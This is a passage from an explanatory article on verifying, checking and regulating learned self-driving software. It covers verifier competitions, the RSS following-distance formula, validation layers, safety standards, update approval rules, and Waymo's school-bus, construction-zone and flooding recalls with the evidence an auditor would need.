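Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may reduce its accuracy. One network in the competition was trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel. It classified 83.5% of its test photos correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% stayed correct under any such change. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

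A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The winning program had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place program had 94. The runner-up had none, although its developers used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a second program could check.

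### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier needs an exact statement of what to prove. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and angles. For a network that takes camera images as input, the statement might be "if a pedestrian is present, the car brakes", but nobody can write an exact definition of which images contain a pedestrian, which is why engineers need a network to detect them.

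The usual substitute is a proof that small changes to the pixels in one photo of a pedestrian don't affect the result. This guarantee is useful for that photo, but it doesn't cover other pedestrians, who may wear different coats and stand in different light.

The competition includes a more ambitious substitute that uses two networks. The first takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a road image with a vehicle at that distance. The second estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which engineers can state in metres instead of pixels. The best programs settled 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. But the proofs cover only images that the first network can generate, so they don't apply to a trailer at night if it never generates one.

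Gigaflow's driving policy would be easier to verify, because it is small and doesn't use images. Engineers could state, for example, that it must brake when a stationary car is 10 to 20 metres ahead, but a proof of this would cover only a single decision. Proving that a whole drive ends safely would also require assumptions about what every other road user might do.

### Checking each plan before the car follows it

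An onboard check avoids the problem of describing everything the network might do, because it only has to judge the path in front of it. A typical design works like this:

1. The learned driver proposes one or more paths for the next few seconds.
2. The check tests each path against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles.
3. The car follows the best path that passes.
4. If no path passes, the car carries out a simple fallback, such as braking in its lane.

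Control engineers have long used a similar design, the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complicated one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites earlier work on using it to upgrade control software safely while the system runs. A car whose driving network changes every few months is in a similar situation. If the limits are fixed formulas, they can stay the same when the network changes, so engineers don't have to retest the check from scratch.

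The best-known limits for cars come from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and called their rules responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The central rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B, and the car behind takes time ρ to react. During that time the car behind may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

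Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The car behind can accelerate at 2 m/s² and is certain to brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

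Engineers choose each number in the formula. If they assume that their own car will also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance falls to about 13 metres. The larger distance protects against weak brakes or a wet road, but at 20 m/s it is a two-second gap, and other drivers may well pull into it in dense traffic.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS don't collide with a car ahead or behind. The proof concerns equations of motion, so it holds whatever the driving network has learned, as long as the real car obeys RSS and moves as the equations assume.

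*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that the RSS rules would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. But some people drive recklessly, so the guarantee for a single car is only that it won't be responsible for an accident, according to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018). The same paper adds that delays in a car's reactions complicate even this guarantee, because it is no longer obvious that every accident has a moment at which one car became responsible.

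### Waymo's validation layer and a truck maker's guardrails

Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls a separate, "AI-based" safety system, is more complicated than a distance formula. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to test every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

An auditor can examine a physical limit just as she can examine the RSS formula. The learned part of the layer raises the same questions as the Driver itself, such as what it learned, where it learned it and what changes when Waymo retrains it. Learning may still be necessary, because a formula can't easily judge whether a van at the kerb is about to pull out. Waymo's description of the layer omits how much of the decision depends on fixed limits, how often the layer rejects a path and what the car does instead.

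PlusAI develops software for self-driving trucks and trains it partly through self-play. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the planner generates several candidate paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints. The truck then takes the best path that passes. Because there are several candidates, rejecting one doesn't automatically mean an emergency stop. But if the same network produced all of them, they may share a mistake. PlusAI gives no measurements of how well Guardrails works.

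### When a check doesn't help

An onboard check that relies on the car's list of detected objects can't protect a road user missing from that list. Suppose a car without a check would have 100 collisions over a certain distance. In 80 of them it detects the other road user but chooses a bad path, and in 20 it doesn't detect them. A perfect check using the same list would prevent the 80 collisions but none of the 20. A check can also fail because of a smaller error, such as a wrong distance measurement. If it requires a 40-metre gap to the car ahead and the system measures a 35-metre gap as 42, the car passes the check although it is too close.

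A check with its own perception would catch more of these cases. Lidar, for instance, measures distances with laser light, so a simple program could use it to detect something solid in the way without recognizing it as a cyclist. Waymo's cars have lidar, but the company's validation layer may still miss some of what the Driver misses, because it appears to use signals from the same foundation model.

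A check also fails if no rule covers the situation. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, with enough space to drive past. A rule about distances and lanes would allow that path, although a sensible driver would turn around. Waymo relies on a vision-language model, part of its learned system, to suggest another route. The same problem arises when road workers have closed a lane that looks open.

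Finally, the fallback can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm, and a human driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she will hit the car at a closing speed of 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h. Under RSS she would be responsible because she was following too closely, but the crash would not have happened without the false alarm.

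False alarms must therefore be extremely rare. A check that examines ten plans a second examines 36,000 an hour. If it rejects one good plan in a million, and each rejection makes the car stop, the car will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can make these stops rarer by loosening the check's limits, but it will then miss more of the dangerous plans.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

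Companies disagree about whether a learned driver needs such a layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argued that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or make confident errors, and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing end-to-end systems.

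Tesla mainly argues that driving depends on judgments that nobody can write down properly. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's view that a network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. For example, a driver at a deep puddle must choose between driving through it and moving briefly into the oncoming lane. A rule against crossing the line would be wrong when the road is empty, and a list of exceptions would never be complete.

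Tesla also considers it cumbersome and limiting to divide the software into modules for perception, prediction and planning, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). A planning module that receives only "pedestrian, 12 metres, standing still" can't take into account that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. If engineers train everything as one network, the part that processes the images can learn to pass on whatever information matters for driving.

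Waymo accepts much of this second argument. The parts of its foundation model exchange learned lists of numbers, and training can adjust all the parts together, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also produces structured outputs that let a separate layer test a path. The two sides therefore disagree less about how to train the network than about whether it should produce outputs a second system can check, and whether that system should be able to overrule the network.

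The first argument is harder for Waymo to answer, because a layer that enforces traffic laws could block a sensible exception, such as crossing a line to avoid a puddle. But that argument applies to rigid rules, and a check meant only to prevent collisions would leave most such judgments to the network. The check would also need its own perception if the network outputs only steering commands, because those commands give it nothing to compare a path with.

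Neither company has published evidence that isolates the effect of a validation layer. Thirumalai said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, but the Axios report includes no measurements. Waymo's low crash rate reflects its whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and the layer, so it can't be used to measure the layer's contribution. Waymo also has reasons beyond its competition with Tesla to promote its design. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company published details of its architecture to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets.

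A fair test would run the same driving network in simulation with the layer switched on and off. Some runs should contain bad plans, and others perception errors, such as a cyclist missing from the list of objects. The testers would count the collisions the layer prevented in each group, along with the needless stops and rear-end crashes it caused.

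## Approving and correcting a system that keeps being retrained

The tests, proofs and onboard checks provide evidence about one version of a system, but a driving company may replace that version within weeks. Someone then has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version. Engineers organize this decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

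### One claim and its evidence

One of the many claims in a robotaxi's safety case might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its red lights and retracts its stop arm. The argument could be that the car detects the bus and its signals, that it stops, and that no other part of the software makes it move off early. Now suppose engineers retrain the driving network and change nothing else.

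| Evidence for the claim | After the weights change |
|---|---|
| State laws on school buses | Still valid |
| A library of school-bus test scenes | Still valid, unless the new network trained on them |
| The old version's results on those scenes | Lapse, so engineers must repeat the tests |
| The old version's record on the road | Counts only as far as engineers can show that the two versions behave alike |
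| Probes showing that the network registers the stop arm | Lapse |
| A proof about an onboard check that uses a fixed formula | Still valid if the check's inputs still meet the proof's assumptions |

The last part of the argument is the hardest to support because it concerns how components interact. An unchanged component can become unsafe when another component starts sending it different inputs.

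New road evidence also takes time to collect. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 5,000 and a new version completes its first week without a violation, its violation rate is below 3 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to three violations a week.

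### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no minimum number of test miles. It lists topics the case must cover, including whether the training data represents the conditions in which the car will drive. The developer must also work out which parts of the case each change affects, and track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the case to be false.

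For the school-bus claim, an indicator might be at most one violation per 100,000 encounters. Three violations in the fleet's first 20,000 encounters would cast doubt on the claim even if nobody was hurt, because at the permitted rate three or more would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work correctly while the network misreads the picture, or the software may do what its designers specified in a situation they hadn't thought of. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers try to find the unknown hazards and reduce the risk from the known ones, and they continue the search after release by monitoring cars in use.

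ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, has the most detail on data. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, from written requirements through collection and labelling to checks and maintenance. It also covers the safety argument for the AI component and monitoring after release. In a self-teaching system, the collection step would need a provenance record like the one outlined earlier.

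All three documents mainly govern what developers examine and write down. Developers choose many of the thresholds themselves, so two companies can follow the same standard and release cars that differ a lot in safety.

### Who has to approve an update

Under UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, a vehicle manufacturer needs an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type. If so, it must go back to them before releasing the update. Otherwise it needs no new approval. The regulation defines software as data as well as instructions, so a new file of weights counts as a software change. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, built around a safety case and monitoring in service.

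The EU applies Regulation No. 156, and in 2022 it adopted its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system and report how their vehicles perform in use. An update that changes an approved part of the driving system needs the approval authority's agreement.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a driving system or its updates in advance. Federal law does require a manufacturer to notify NHTSA when it finds a safety defect, even if it has already repaired every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a May 2025 recall of cars that had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had finished updating the cars' software the previous December, so the recall was a public record of a repair that was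 already complete.

States can be stricter, because companies may need a state permit to run driverless cars. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules let the department restrict where or how a fleet operates, and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations.

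### Approving future changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to deal with repeated retraining. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

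Suppose a program detects 90% of cases of diabetic eye disease from photographs. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from two new camera models, but release the new version only if it detects at least 88% of cases in a fresh set of patients.

A test that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If each version had to come within 2 percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80% and all pass. A fixed minimum prevents this.

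The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar idea. Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. But the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to the vehicle-approval rules.

A plan of this kind would be harder to write for a driving system. The eye program gives one answer per patient, and a doctor can check whether it was right. In a car, better predictions of other drivers' movements can change how the car behaves at a crossing, in a queue or beside a bus. A plan that tested only the predictions could let through an update that makes the car more dangerous. Waymo's school-bus recall involved a change to the part of the software that makes these predictions.

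### The school-bus repair

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the investigation the agency opened on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

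Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that manufacturers file for a recall. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, when the car was waiting at a school bus, the software sometimes classified its own car as in the way, and the car drove on.

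By this account, the fault came from a feature people had designed, combined with a change elsewhere in the software. Waymo doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was a retrained network or rewritten code. The filing contains nothing about training data, so it provides no basis for blaming data the system generated itself.

The fault was rare enough for ordinary testing to miss. Waymo linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At the assumed 5,000 encounters a week, that is about one citation per 3,000 encounters. If violations were equally rare, a random sample of 1,000 simulated encounters would have about a 70% chance of containing none. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. A test aimed at this interaction could have found the fault much faster, but only if someone had already suspected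 a problem there.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. A week later, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, was still asking Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. The company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

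The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four in Austin between 11 December and 12 January, bringing the city's total since August to 24. In early December, the school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director counted two or three more violations after that.

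The November update may have fixed the fault that Waymo described but left others in place. Waymo attributed 12 citations to that fault, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Austin's count begins in August 2025, and Blad reports that Atlanta's begins in May. If any of those violations happened before the August release reached the cars, they must have had another cause.

A later violation involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove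 past the extended stop arms. An auditor who examined only the network's weights would not find the remote assistant's mistake.

### What the federal query can establish

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency has not concluded that the repair failed.

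Most incidents can fall after the repair even if it greatly improved the system, because the period after it is much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the repair had cut the weekly rate by 70%, those 36 weeks would still have produced as many incidents as about 11 weeks at the old rate, which is more than the nine weeks before the repair.

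Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If that account is complete, it is good evidence of progress. March to early November includes about 20 school weeks, and zero citations in that time puts the rate below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, about 91% lower than the 1.7 a week of the previous autumn. But later updates may have produced much of the improvement, since violations continued into January.

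The claim also comes from Waymo, and citations don't capture every violation. Austin has cameras on all its school buses, and its police review the footage, but other districts may miss more violations. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's public filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check how many violations led to no citation.

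### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo also had trouble with freeway roadworks, and its account of the cause was less specific. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of such closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

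Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. These causes need different repairs. A network that doesn't recognize a line of cones at night may need more examples of cones, but more examples won't help one that recognizes the line and crosses it to avoid a slow truck.

The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The 13 earlier events occurred on only three dates, so nine days of driving could not have shown whether the update worked. Waymo must have relied on other tests, but the filing doesn't include their results.

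Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited the roadworks incidents and a car that had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The department said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

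Waymo suspended driverless freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same day, it filed a second recall for cars that might not respond properly to officers directing traffic. It had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

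The June repair didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Eleven incidents in 40 days would be an improvement if the cars had passed far more closures than in the spring, but Waymo's recall reports don't include the number of closures passed. Several cars may also have made the same mistake at the same closure, as perhaps happened with the seven on 18 May, so an auditor should count the closures where cars went wrong as well as the cars.

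The flooded-lane recall of May 2026 covers 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. In its reply, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

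Unlike retraining, restricting where a car drives can work before anyone knows why the car failed. A regulator can also easily check whether driverless cars are staying off the freeway. A narrower restriction is less reliable because the company has to know where the hazard will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the interim restrictions were evidently not enough.

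### What an outside auditor would still need

In the three Part 573 reports, Waymo left the "description of the cause" field blank but explained some of the causes elsewhere on the forms. The explanations help answer each of the questions involved in tracing, but none is detailed enough for an outsider to confirm.

| Question | What the filings disclose | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
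| Where did the behaviour come from? | For school buses, the release and the kind of change that triggered it | Whether training produced the change, and the provenance of any new data |
| What rule was the car following? | A description in words of the mistaken priority | Incident logs and the software versions involved, to rerun the events |
| In which situations does it fail? | The affected vehicles and some of the incidents | All incidents, with the number of school buses and closures encountered by each version |
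| Did the repair work? | What the update should do and when cars received it | Test results before and after, including any situations the new version handles worse |

NHTSA can demand more than it publishes, so its investigators may already have some of this. With the right software versions, an auditor could test Waymo's explanation of the school-bus fault directly by running the old and new prediction methods on the same simulated school-bus encounters, each with the priority-vehicle feature on and off. She would also repeat one version unchanged as a control. If Waymo is right, cars should move off early far more often with the new method and the feature together than in the other three combinations. If they also do so with the feature off, there is another fault that the November 2025 repair didn't address.
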